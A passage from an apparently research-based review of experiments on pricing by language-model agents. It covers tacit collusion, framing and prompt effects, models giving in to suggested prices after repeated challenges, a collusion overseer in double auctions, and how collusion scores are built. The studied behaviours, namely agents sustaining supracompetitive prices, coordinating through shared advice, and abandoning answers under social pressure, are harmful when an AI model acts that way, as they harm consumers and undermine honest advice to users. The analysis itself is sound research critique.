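A more useful instruction would tell the agent what to do, such as to choose the price that would earn the most this period if the competitor repeated its last price. Two firms that started at the monopoly price of 1.925 and followed this rule exactly would move to 1.66, then 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, approaching the Nash price. If they started at 1.044, they would move up to 1.33 and then 1.42, so the rule also corrects prices that are too low.

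Keppo and colleagues' myopic agents come closest to a test of this idea, because their goal also covers only the current period. With that goal, the 32B DeepSeek model charged the Nash price, but GPT-5-mini charged far less, possibly because it did not work out the pricing rule that the goal implies. Giving GPT-5-mini the rule in plain words would show whether it prices near cost because it doesn't know the rule or because it can't follow it.

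## Language, suggested prices, pressure and automatic rewriting

Other experiments have changed parts of the prompt that are less directly about competition than an instruction not to collude. One team translated the prompt into another language, another added a price that someone had supposedly suggested, a third added a message from the chief executive, and a fourth had a language model write advice for the agents.

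### The same market in English and Portuguese

Veras Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, ran the same duopoly in both languages. They work at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for both firms. A run lasted 400 rounds, and each agent saw the results of the past 20. Demand follows a simpler formula than in the logit market:

q₁ = 1400 − 200·p₁ + 100·p₂

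Firm 2's formula mirrors this, and each unit costs $2. Each firm earns $3,200 per round at the Nash price of $6 and $3,600 at the monopoly price of $8.

The table shows the median price and average profit of firm 1 and firm 2. In the second and third rows, the prompt also encourages the agents to "actively explore your price to obtain more profit". In the third, the agents can talk to each other before setting prices.

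| Condition | English: prices | English: profits | Portuguese: prices | Portuguese: profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 6.80 / 6.20 | 3,171 / 3,184 | 7.10 / 7.00 | 3,546 / 3,443 |
| Encouraged to explore | 7.30 / 7.30 | 3,331 / 3,411 | 8.30 / 8.30 | 3,555 / 3,560 |
| Encouraged to explore, with chat | 6.79 / 6.82 | 3,076 / 3,094 | 4.95 / 5.44 | 2,704 / 2,753 |

With plain instructions, the Portuguese prices were $0.55 higher on average. The English agents scored −0.06 on the collusion index and the Portuguese agents 0.74, so translating the prompt seems to have taken the market from none of the collusive profit to about three quarters of it. The English agents charged more than the Nash price in 68 percent of rounds, but their prices varied so much that they gained nothing from it.

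When the agents could communicate, the order reversed, and the Portuguese agents charged about $1.60 less than the English ones and less than the Nash price. Veras Neves and Bussmann write that Portuguese did better on prices and profits in this condition, but their own numbers show the opposite. The Portuguese agents also sold more units, which is consistent with their lower prices.

None of these differences can be compared with run-to-run variation, because Veras Neves and Bussmann chose "representative runs" to present and don't report how many others they ran or how much those differed. Each entry therefore describes a single market, and the standard deviations measure only how much prices moved from round to round within a run. Differences due to chance could be large, since in the English run with plain instructions, two firms with the same model and prompt had median prices $0.60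 apart, more than the $0.55 gap between the languages.

More runs would be cheap, since a Gemini run costs about $0.18 and 20 in each language would cost about $7. Using several independent translations would also help separate the effect of language from that of word choice, because a single translation could be slightly more cautious or forceful than the original. The researchers also tested Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, but only in Portuguese, so its results can't be used to compare the languages.

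Encouraging Gemini to explore raised its prices by $0.80 in English and $1.25 in Portuguese. P2 also encourages exploration, yet P2 agents charged less than P1 agents. If the increase persisted over more runs, it would suggest that P2 lowers prices because of its reminder about undercutting, not its invitation to explore. The result for Lee and Park's Prompt B, which contains only such a reminder, is consistent with this explanation.

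### A suggested price in the prompt

People who ask a model for a price often mention one themselves. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, measured how much this affects the recommended price, using 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the study, a single adviser recommends a launch price for a premium T-shirt, with no market, rival, sales data or later period in which to correct a mistake.

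The adviser reads a description of the product, which costs $12 to make and belongs to a category that sells for $40 to $95. Without a suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97. Cohen and Hage-Youssef then varied four factors:

- the suggested price, from $10 to $1,000;
- its source, such as an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey or another language model;
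- whether the suggestion came before or after the model's first answer;
- how complete the product description was.

The table shows the average change across all seven sources when the suggestion came first. The "pull" is that change as a share of the difference between the model's usual price and the suggested price.

| Claude: suggested | Change | Pull | GPT-5.4 Mini: suggested | Change | Pull |
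|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 2% | $10 | −$5.26 | 11% |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 13% | $26 | −$8.30 | 27% |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 46% | $47 | −$4.51 | 45% |
| $65 | +$0.49 | – | $58 | +$3.55 | – |
| $78 | +$6.41 | 45% | $70 | +$11.42 | 88% |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 15% | $90 | +$17.76 | 54% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 5% | $160 | +$12.74 | 12% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% | $1,000 | +$5.55 | 1% |

Both models gave less weight to a suggestion as it became less plausible. Claude also took the source into account. A suggestion of $52 lowered its price by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey, but by only $2.66 if it came from an intern. GPT-5.4 Mini was less consistent. A suggestion of $70 changed its price by about $11, whoever made it. When the suggestion was $58, its usual answer, it recommended $60.52 on average, and $63.04 if the suggestion came from an intern, so a suggested price doesn't always pull the answer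 towards itself.

Some movement towards the consulting firm's estimate is reasonable, because the adviser has no sales data and the estimate is evidence about what customers will pay. A careful human adviser would also move a little towards an informed opinion, though Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the whole effect confirmation bias. The experiment can't show how much movement would be right, because the T-shirt has no known best price.

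#### Suggesting the price after the first answer

The effect of when a price is suggested is harder to defend. In another set of conversations, the model first gave its own price. The user then asked if it was sure and said that an intern (or one of the other sources) had suggested a different price as the right one. If the model kept its price, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times.

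Claude recommended exactly $78 in 15 percent of cases when the suggestion came first, but in 98 percent after a single challenge. In one conversation it recommended $48, then switched to $160 when told of an intern's suggestion, and justified the change by reclassifying the T-shirt as a luxury item. After up to five challenges, Claude had adopted $160 in 83 percent of conversations, but $10, which is below cost, in only 13 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini was much less likely to adopt a suggested price. It adopted $70 in 32 percent of conversations after a single challenge, and never adopted $10 or $160.

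Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute much of this to the question "Are you sure?", but every challenge also included a price and a source. A follow-up with only that question would show whether doubt alone changes the answer.

Both models were clearly susceptible to suggested prices even with the full description, which gave exact costs and margins. When the researchers replaced those figures with ranges, Claude's usual price fell by less than $2, and it adopted the $52 suggestion in 34 percent of cases instead of 23 percent.

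Cohen has a commercial connection to the subject through his work with Charles River Associates (CRA), an economic consultancy. The study's title page gives his affiliation as McGill University, where he is a professor. CRA's *Confirmation bias in LLM pricing recommendations* (2026) describes the study as the work of "CRA's Maxime Cohen". His profile, published alongside CRA's *Beyond the binary*, lists Google, Microsoft and Uber among his clients and mentions a recent court case about price gouging. A firm that sells pricing expertise could benefit from evidence that off-the-shelf models give unreliable advice. An independent replication would therefore be useful, and should be easy because the data, prompts and code are public.

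#### The price ceiling as a suggestion

Every prompt also includes a price ceiling, which could influence the pricing agents. Fish and colleagues set it at 2.34 times the monopoly price, a multiple they drew at random from the range 1.5 to 2.5.

The closest comparison to this ceiling in the T-shirt study is the suggested price of $160, which is 2.5 times Claude's usual price and 2.8 times GPT-5.4 Mini's. It raised Claude's prices by 8 percent and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 22 percent. P1 prices were roughly 14 percent higher than P2 prices, so a ceiling with a similar effect would change prices about as much as the choice of prefix does. Both groups of agents saw the same ceiling, so it could raise prices under both prefixes but couldn't by itself explain the gap between them.

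The effect may be smaller for a pricing agent, because a price ceiling is not a recommendation and the agent has 300 periods of sales data to learn from. GPT-4 reliably found the monopoly price when it was the only seller, so this feedback can evidently correct a bad first guess. With two sellers, feedback is less decisive, because many prices can be stable and early prices may influence which ones the agents settle on.

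Some agents seem to use the ceiling as a target. In markets for identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that a P1-style agent may periodically reset its price to the ceiling. Riemer and colleagues' agents also priced just below the ceiling when letters replaced the ordinary words in their prompt. Running P1 with ceilings of 1.5 and 2.34 times the monopoly price, and changing nothing else, would measure the ceiling's effect directly.

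### A message from the chief executive

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put sellers under pressure in a different kind of market, a double auction. Buyers name the prices they would pay, and sellers name the prices they would accept. A program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each trade takes place at the midpoint of the two. Five buyers and five sellers, most of them run by GPT-4.1, trade metal for 30 rounds, and each can trade one lot per round. A lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer.

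In the pressure condition, which Agrawal and colleagues call "urgency", the sellers' prompt ends with a message from the chief executive. He or she tells sellers that buyers need the metal and the company has limited stock. The message adds that management now scores each seller on the average price of its completed trades, and that a seller that doesn't keep "healthy profit margins" will be "decommissioned".

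The table gives average trade prices with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column is an estimate, equal to total profit divided by the average margin per lot. The sellers could have sold at most 150 lots.

| Condition | Average trade price | Profit of all sellers | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot talk | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 | 79 |
| Sellers can talk | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 | 43 |
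| Can talk, message from the chief executive | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 | 23 |
| Can talk, with an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 | 58 |
| Can talk, with both | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 | 28 |

The message raised the average trade price by $5.74, which is more than four standard errors, but the sellers seem to have sold about half as many lots. Their total profit was lower, although the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

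The content of the message makes this look less like a failure to resist pressure. The prompt's original goal is maximum profit, but the new score depends on the average price of completed trades. A seller can improve that score by refusing every low-priced sale, even a profitable one. Limited stock is another good reason to hold out, since a lot sold cheaply now may not be available for a better offer later. The message therefore combines the sender's authority with a new incentive, a threat and new facts about the market. A message from the chief executive that only repeated the profit goal would isolate the effect of authority.

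At the start of each session, the researchers gave each seller a random ask between $95 and $100. The lowest of five such asks is $95.83 on average. Trades took place at about $96, as they would have if the sellers had kept their opening asks and waited for the buyers to raise their bids. So the message may have stopped the sellers from lowering their asks rather than led them to coordinate an increase.

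Whether $96 is supracompetitive depends on the benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues use $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But at any price between $80 and $100, each of the five sellers wants to sell one lot and each of the five buyers wants to buy one. Supply therefore equals demand throughout that range, and economic theory doesn't single out $90 as the competitive price.

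#### Pressure and conversation are separate treatments

Letting sellers talk had a smaller and less certain effect. With 10 sessions per condition, the average price was $2.81 higher when they could talk, a little under two standard errors, and total profit was lower. The $5.74 increase from the message is in addition to this, because sellers could talk both with and without the message.

The two effects may still interact. In one session, a seller reminded the others that the chief executive cared about average trade prices and urged them to keep their prices above a particular figure. Conversation may have helped turn the pressure into a common policy. Agrawal and colleagues did not test the message on sellers who couldn't talk to each other, so the two effects can't be separated.

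In the runs with an overseer, the sellers' prompt warns that they will lose their licence if they collude, and a second model reads their messages every round. If it finds strong evidence of collusion, the program limits all later messages to five characters. Prices fell to $86.24 with this arrangement, but either the warning or the message limit could have caused the fall. When the chief executive's message was also present, the overseer made almost no difference to the price.

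In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) wanted to see whether collusion persists after its cause is gone. Cahyono piloted the auction with seller chat and pressure on margins, using a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, but abandoned it because new agents did not behave competitively to begin with.

### Letting a model rewrite the instructions

In all of these experiments, a person wrote the prompt, but companies increasingly use language models to improve the prompts of other language models. Tian (2026) asked what happens if they do this for pricing agents. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.2 both sets the prices and rewrites the instructions.

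The agents' system prompt has a fixed part, which tells them to maximise profit and explore a wide range of prices, and an empty space for extra advice. It also recommends against pricing above a stated limit. The loop works as follows:

1. Two agents with identical instructions compete in four markets, each with different demand and each lasting 30 periods. An agent sees its own prices, costs, sales and profits, its rival's prices and its own earlier notes.
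2. The program collects a record for each agent in each market, eight in all.
3. The rewriting model reads the current advice and the first record, and revises the advice. It then revises the result in light of the second record, and continues until it has used all eight.
4. Both agents receive the new advice, and the process starts again.

Tian ran the rewriting loop for three rounds. To keep the firms from communicating secretly through the advice, Tian limited the rewriting model to ordinary characters and barred it from mentioning specific prices or profits.

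The advice became long and detailed. After the first round, it told agents to consider their price relative to the competitor's. The second version added that they should "ratchet" upward when competitors' prices drift up. The third told them to avoid matching a competitor's price or charging the highest price in the market, and to stop experimenting sooner.

Tian describes these rules as mechanisms of tacit coordination. That description fits the advice to follow prices upward, although a seller with no interest in collusion would also raise its price when its rival becomes more expensive. The description fits the third version less well, because its preferred position is to be clearly cheaper than the competition, and two firms that both kept trying to be cheaper would push prices down. Removing one rule at a time would show which rules affect prices.

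#### What changed over the three rounds

Total profit did not change significantly in any round, but each firm's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit in round 3 than at the start (p = 0.0303). Tian interprets this as better coordination.

The two results are compatible because the distance depends on how the firms divide the profit. Suppose each firm's share of the monopoly profit is 33.75. If one firm earns 40 and the other 20, their average distance from that share is 10. If both earn 30, the average distance falls to 3.75, though the total is still 60. A smaller distance can therefore mean that the firms split the same profit more evenly, which need not make customers worse off. Tian's plots show steadier prices after rewriting, but the average price in each round would be a better measure of harm to customers.

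The p-value is also weak evidence by itself. If Tian compared each of the three later rounds with the start on both measures, there were six tests. Even if rewriting had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 17 percent of the time. The p-value is above the significance threshold after a standard correction, whether for all six tests (0.0083) or for only the three tests of distance (0.0167).

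Each round also has only four markets, and the two firms in a market are not independent observations. More importantly, the loop ran only once. Another run might produce quite different advice, just as another run of a market can end at a different price. Tian tested the final advice in four new markets, where prices were again stable. This shows that one text works in other markets, but it doesn't show that the loop reliably produces such texts.

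#### One text for both rivals

The two firms share a model and receive the same advice, and the rewriting model draws on both firms' private records. Tian describes the rewriting model's purpose as maximising "aggregate profit". If this includes the profits of both firms, the rewriting model has the same goal as a monopolist, even though each agent is told only to maximise its own user's profit.

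A real counterpart would be two competitors that hire the same consultant, share their accounts with them and follow the same recommendations. High prices would be much less surprising there than between firms that improve their prompts separately. The advice can't include numbers, so it can't name a price to agree on, but a shared rule for reacting to a competitor could still help the firms coordinate.

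### Which changes should affect a rational seller

A rational seller should charge the same price whether the prompt is in English or Portuguese, because translating it doesn't change the seller's goal or information. If the difference in Veras Neves and Bussmann's runs proved reliable, it would be a framing effect in the strict sense.

A suggested price differs because it can contain information. A seller that doesn't know what customers will pay should give some weight to an informed source, and less as its own sales data accumulate. But the same suggestion should count for about as much after the seller's first answer as before it. A challenge shows that the user disagrees, which may justify a further small change, but hardly Claude's jump from 15 to 98 percent adoption. A price ceiling can reasonably rule out prices above it, but an agent with a long sales history has little reason to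 let the ceiling influence prices far below it.

The chief executive's message introduces a score based on average price, so it changes the seller's objective as well as the wording of the prompt. A seller following its instructions should therefore raise prices, which makes the increase in the auction poor evidence that agents are sensitive to tone or authority.

Tian's rewriting doesn't change the agents' stated goals, but the agents don't have the demand formula, so good advice could reasonably change what they charge. A seller that already had the best strategy would not need the advice. The rival's behaviour also changes, though, and even a perfectly informed seller would have to respond to that. Giving each firm its own rewriting model, with access only to that firm's records, would show whether prompts improved separately also lead to high prices or whether the firms need to share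 a text.

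## What a collusion score measures if wording can change it

Researchers usually report a collusion score as a property of a model, but one clause in the instructions can shift the same model from partly collusive to competitive behaviour. Fish and colleagues found this in an auction experiment with GPT-4 in March 2024. Two bidders compete for an item worth v to each of them, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If they compete, both bid about v and earn nothing. If both bid close to zero, each wins half the auctions and earns up to 0.5v on average.

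Both prompts set long-run profit as the goal and encouraged the same exploration, but each included a different reminder. One was that lower bids lead to lower payments, and so to higher profits when the agent wins. The other was that higher bids are more likely to win. Over 12 runs per prompt, agents reminded about payments earned 0.115v on average, or 23 percent of the collusive maximum. Agents reminded about winning earned 0.006v, or about 1 percent. Both reminders are true and fairly obvious, so it is hard to say which property of GPT-4 the 23 percent measures.

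### Four explanations for a high score

The usual explanation is that strategic agents keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish undercutting. If so, rewording the prompt should matter little unless it changes an agent's goal or what it expects of its rival. But patient firms can sustain many different prices, so a few words might move two strategic agents from one stable price to another.

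An agent may instead do more of whatever the prompt stresses. Or it may overcharge by mistake because it has not found the price that would earn more. Mistakes should produce a wide spread of prices that doesn't shift consistently up or down when the wording changes.

A fourth possibility is habit learned from training text. A model trained on many warnings about price wars may avoid price cuts without working out whether they would be profitable. Fish and colleagues suggest that public documents on antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own, could teach models to price collusively. They also note that tracing a model's output to particular training documents is an unsolved problem, which makes the idea hard to test directly.

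These explanations predict different results in three simple experiments:

| Source of the high price | Reword the same goal | Make only the current period count | Fix the rival's price at 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy based on threats | Little change, or a jump between stable prices | Falls to the Nash price | Agent learns that cuts go unpunished and moves to about 1.66 |
| Cues in the prompt | Follows whatever the new wording stresses | Falls if the prompt stresses the present | Depends on the cue |
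| Failure to find the best reply | No consistent direction | Stays high | Stays well away from 1.66 |
| Habit from training text | Changes with the vocabulary | Changes if the new words have strong associations | Follows a familiar pattern, such as matching the rival |

GPT-5.2's pricing is the most likely to reflect a strategy, because the model retaliated against price cuts only when given a long-run goal. The behavior of Riemer and colleagues' 7B model looks more like a mixture of error and habit, since it priced poorly even as the only seller and relied heavily on ordinary words such as "price".

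It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 follows cues in the prompt. The auction results and the gap between P1 and P2 suggest that it does, but its behaviour doesn't change with every added sentence. Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with randomly varying demand and warned the agents that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Over 21 runs per prompt, both groups still priced above the Nash level, and P1 agents still charged more than P2 agents (p < 0.001). An agent that follows cues would also be expected to behave this way, because the warning favours neither high nor low prices.

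They also paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent in 21 runs. The P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent, so GPT-4 evidently takes its rival into account. But the P1 agent still charged more than the P2 agent and earned less. An agent enforcing a high price would more likely match its rival's price, or undercut it until the rival raised its price. Accepting the smaller profit looks more like price leadership, or a failure to find the best reply. Either way, a P1 agent's price depends on its opponent, so a score from matched pairs describes the pair as much as the model.

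The explanations can also combine. A cue may lead an agent to a high price, and too little experimentation may keep it there. Fixing the rival's price would help detect this and would halve the cost of a normal run, because only one firm needs a model. Against a rival that always charges 1.925, moving from 1.925 to 1.66 raises profit by 22 percent, and no punishment follows. If an agent still charges 1.925 after 300 periods, a reasonable fear of retaliation can't be the reason.

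### Price and profit can rank models differently

Researchers have to choose a collusion score before asking why it is high, because the choice can change which model and prompt look more collusive. GPT-5.2 with P1 looks more collusive than GPT-4 with P2 if the score uses average prices, and less collusive if it uses average profits. The table shows both scores, calculated from the averages and medians that Fish and colleagues report.

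| | Price | Price index | Profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with P1, average | 1.79 | 0.70 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 with P2, average | 1.689 | 0.48 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1, median | 1.72 | 0.55 | 29.19 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with P2, median | 1.663 | 0.42 | 28.36 | 0.53 |

The disagreement comes from how much prices vary around their average. Suppose half the runs settle at 1.50 and the other half at 2.08. The average price is 1.79, but average profit is lower than if every firm charged 1.79, because neither price earns as much. Profit falls further if the two prices occur in the same market, because the firm charging 1.50 takes most of the customers at a thin margin and the firm charging 2.08 sells very little.

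| Prices | Average profit | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm charges 1.79 | 32.5 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Both firms charge 1.50 in half the runs and 2.08 in the rest | 27.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| One firm charges 1.50 and its rival 2.08 in every run | 24.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In these three cases alone, a price index of 0.70 is compatible with profit indices from 0.20 to 0.89. GPT-5.2's average profit was 5.3 below what two firms would earn by always charging its average price, compared with 1.5 below for GPT-4 with P2. Prices that change from period to period also produce such a shortfall, and the published averages don't show how much each kind of variation contributed.

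GPT-5.2 has the higher median on both indices, so a few unusual runs probably caused the reversal. A reader who sees only one average couldn't know this, so a study should report both indices and plot the individual runs.

### High prices and collusive conduct

Fish and colleagues have changed how they describe their main result. In the March 2024 abstract, they wrote that the agents "autonomously collude in oligopoly settings", but by August 2026 the abstract said instead that the agents reach supracompetitive prices. The newer wording is easier to defend because it describes an outcome without claiming how the agents sustain it. The title still refers to collusion, however, and the passage on GPT-5.2 concludes that the model exhibits "autonomous algorithmic collusion". The paper defines collusion broadly enough to include high prices that nobody designed.

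Keppo and colleagues defend the focus on outcomes by arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and that nobody can yet observe that process inside a language model. They add that a court likewise can't verify whether executives reached a high price by game theory or by rules of thumb, so enforcement targets conduct instead of reasoning.

This is a good argument against trying to infer an agent's reasoning, but it doesn't make price a sufficient test of collusion. Conduct is separate from both reasoning and outcomes, and we can test it without access to the model's reasoning by cutting one firm's price and watching how the rival responds. Keppo and colleagues themselves use two criteria, that prices converge and that they stay above the Nash level. Two agents that stop experimenting at 1.80, without ever trying 1.61, would meet both.

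The cause of a high price also affects what a regulator should do. If agents overcharge by mistake, a better model or a new competitor may solve the problem, because a firm that cuts its price will gain customers and keep them. If agents punish price cuts, a better model may make the problem worse, and a new competitor will face retaliation. If the cause is a phrase in the prompt, the simplest remedy is to change the phrase.

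An experiment that doesn't test conduct can still make sound claims about outcomes. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), a simulation of how information delays affect algorithmic prices, includes no forced price cuts and limits its estimates to prices in its simulated market.

If harm to consumers is what matters, neither index measures it directly. Economists use consumer surplus, the value customers place on what they buy beyond what they pay. In this market it equals

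25 · ln[1 + exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25)].

Consumer surplus is 71.5 at the Nash price and 32.7 at the monopoly price, so full collusion costs customers 38.8 per period. When both firms charge 1.79, customers lose 28.3, or 73 percent of that amount. If both firms charge 1.50 in half of the runs and 2.08 in the other half, customers lose 67 percent of it on average. When one firm charges 1.50 and its rival 2.08, they lose only 42 percent of it, because most of them can buy from the cheaper firm.

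The price index is 0.70 in all three cases, so it overstates the harm when a cheap alternative is available. The profit index understates the harm in the second and third cases, because erratic pricing reduces firms' own profits as well as hurting their customers. Anyone who accepts Keppo and colleagues' argument should therefore report the loss in consumer surplus, which researchers can calculate from the prices they already record.

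### Whether a valid score can depend on the instructions

A collusion score can be valid even if wording changes it. Most people drive more slowly in the rain, but some drive faster than others in any weather, and a measure of driving speed can capture both facts. A model's tendency to price high may likewise be real and still depend on its instructions. Researchers must then report the instructions with the score, and a claim that one model is more collusive than another should hold under more than one prompt.

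Design details also change the results of Q-learning algorithms, which read no instructions. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared two ways of updating the algorithm's table of prices, and *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) explains the difference. An asynchronous algorithm updates only the entry for the price it has just charged. A synchronous algorithm updates every entry, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual choice. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports that the synchronous algorithms competed prices down to marginal cost, while the asynchronous ones reached supracompetitive prices.

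The logit market illustrates why. Suppose two algorithms choose between 1.60 and 1.925, ignore the future, and always charge the price with the higher recorded profit. In the past, each earned 27.3 when both charged 1.60. Now both charge 1.925 and each earns 33.75. Asynchronous algorithms will stay at 1.925, because neither ever updates the profit it recorded for 1.60.

A synchronous algorithm calculates that a price of 1.60 would have earned 40.7 against a rival charging 1.925. If it gives new information half the weight, its entry for 1.60 rises from 27.3 to 34.0 after one update. That is more than the 33.75 entry for 1.925, so it cuts its price, and so does its rival. Both then stay at 1.60, since either would earn only 17.1 by returning to 1.925 alone.

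Neither result depends on threats. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain the difference theoretically for algorithms that, like those in Asker and co-authors' experiment, give no weight to future profit. With asynchronous learning, the firms can settle in either of two regions, whereas synchronous learning always leads them to the lower price.

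This comparison shows that language models are not uniquely sensitive to how researchers set them up. It is a weaker defence of the score itself, because the asynchronous algorithms charge high prices only because they have not learned that a price cut would be profitable. The comparison also gives an example of how to investigate sensitivity. Asker and co-authors changed one component, and theory then explained why it mattered. Nobody has explained as precisely how P1 affects GPT-4.

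#### People respond to presentation too

Human choices also depend on how the options are presented. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes, whose contents are initially hidden, and can give up points to reveal them one cell at a time. Random play earns 150 points on average and the best possible play about 184, according to calculations in an earlier version of the paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025).

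In some rounds, players could accept or decline a basket offered as the default. People chose that basket 51 percent of the time when it was not the default and 88 percent of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models did not differ significantly from people.

Accepting the default is often sensible, because it is the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their value. Suggestions are a better test of excessive sensitivity, because the program picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted 35 percent of suggestions that came before they had chosen. GPT-5 accepted 64 percent with minimal reasoning effort and 60 percent with low effort, but at its usual setting its rate was not significantly different from people's. More reasoning also made the other models less likely to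 follow early suggestions, but required more computation.

The game has no rival and no prices, so it doesn't show how people would respond to P1 and P2. But it weakens the objection that a real tendency can't depend on presentation, since a default shifted people's choices by 37 percentage points. It also suggests asking whether an agent's response is in proportion to the information in the cue, which is a better question than whether wording matters at all. P2's reminder about undercutting gave GPT-4 no new information, so any effect it had looks more like a response to a random suggestion than to a useful default.

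The results also support measuring conduct separately from outcomes. When the game offered a default, people earned 175 points and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179, so earnings alone would not distinguish the models that accepted every default from people. Cherep and colleagues found that models often differed from people more in how they searched and responded to cues than in what they earned.

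### What the EconEvals scores cover

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) make a more careful attempt to measure a model's tendencies. To indicate whether each score is meaningful, they pair it with a competency score, which measures whether the model can pursue a single clear goal in a similar setting, and a reliability score, which measures how consistently the model behaves. One of their tests, Collusiveness versus Competitiveness, uses the standard duopoly with 300-period runs. They describe its results as preliminary because such runs are expensive.

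The collusiveness score is the price index for the last 50 periods, cut off at 0 and 1 and averaged over runs. Competency is the number of times in three runs that the model finds the monopoly price when it is the only seller. Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the collusiveness score across runs. Each model played 21 runs, except GPT-4.1, which played 12.

| Model | Collusiveness | Competency | Reliability |
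|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3/3 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2/3 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3/3 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3/3 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0/3 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3/3 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3/3 | 0.94 |

The competency score helps rule out some mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro never found the monopoly price, so its collusion score of 0.29 may reflect poor pricing more than any preference for high prices. But the competency test uses a lone seller, which never has to undercut anyone, so a model could pass and still overlook a profitable price cut in a duopoly. That is the mistake most easily confused with collusion, and adding a rival with a fixed price would test for it.

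The cut-offs make random errors look like collusion. Suppose a model's runs end at 1.273 and 1.673 equally often, so that its average price is the Nash price. The low runs score 0 instead of −0.44, but the high runs still score 0.44, so the model's average score is 0.22. Garra's P2 agents, whose average price was below the Nash price, would also score above 0 because some of their runs ended above it.

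The cut-offs also affect reliability. GPT-5's runs average 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they can't vary much, and its reliability couldn't have been lower than about 0.80. For a model that averages near 0.50, the minimum is about 0.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reliability of 0.61 is therefore close to the minimum, which suggests that its runs tended towards opposite ends of the scale. Comparing the two models' reliability directly would be misleading.

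#### Variation between prompts

The reliability score measures only variation between runs of the same setup. If a model scored 0.10 in every run with one prompt and 0.90 in every run with another, its reliability would be a perfect 1 with each prompt. GPT-5's reliability of 0.94 is therefore little evidence of how it would behave with different instructions. The later GPT-5.2 had a price index of about 0.70 with P1, but the model, reasoning effort and agent design had also changed, so the prompt may not be the reason.

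*EconEvals* tests prompt robustness, but for a score that measures patience rather than collusion. The researchers asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculated the interest rate that best fitted the answers. To vary the prompt, they gave the user one of 36 names. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the score, and the name explained only 0.31 percent.

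That is reassuring about names, which should not affect how much a person values future money. But P1 and P2 contain different pricing advice, so the name test can't show how a collusiveness score would respond to them. Results from the patience test moved more when a relevant part of the question changed, though some models were much steadier than others. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied annual interest rate was 24.8 percent for a one-month wait and 9.0 percent for a five-year wait, while GPT-5's stayed between 4.7 and 5.4 percent.

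*EconEvals* recommends using such scores mainly to rank models, without reading too much into the exact numbers. Rankings can also depend on the prompt. In Lee and Park's two-firm markets, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with Prompt A and much lower with Prompt B. This reversal could be due to chance, but testing with a single prompt could not reveal a real reversal.

#### Checking a score against other behaviour

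To have construct validity, a score should give consistent results, agree with other measures of the same property, and predict behaviour outside the test. Fish and colleagues call this kind of generalisation the gold standard, and look for it with a test in which a model assigns work and must trade off a company's revenue against equal pay. Developers whose models favoured equality also tended to have models that people rated as more slanted towards the US Democratic Party. The comparison is a weak test because it groups models by developer and covers only four developers.

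They report no such check for collusiveness. One check would be whether models with higher scores are also more likely to retaliate against a forced price cut. Another would be whether scores from the silent duopoly predict which models collude when they can communicate, as language models did in an experiment by the company Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues cite. If the scores predicted this, they would be much better evidence of a general tendency to collude. If they didn't, "average price in this duopoly" would be a more accurate name for the measure.

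### Reporting a score over many prompts

Researchers would get a better score by varying the prompt as well as repeating runs. They would collect several prompts that set the same goal in different words, run each one several times, and report the spread between prompts next to the average. They would separately score prompts that change the goal, such as those with a discount factor of 0 or an anti-collusion instruction.

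In an invented example, two models each play 10 runs with each of five prompts. The standard deviation of the price index between runs with the same prompt is 0.20 for both models. The table shows each model's average price index for each prompt.

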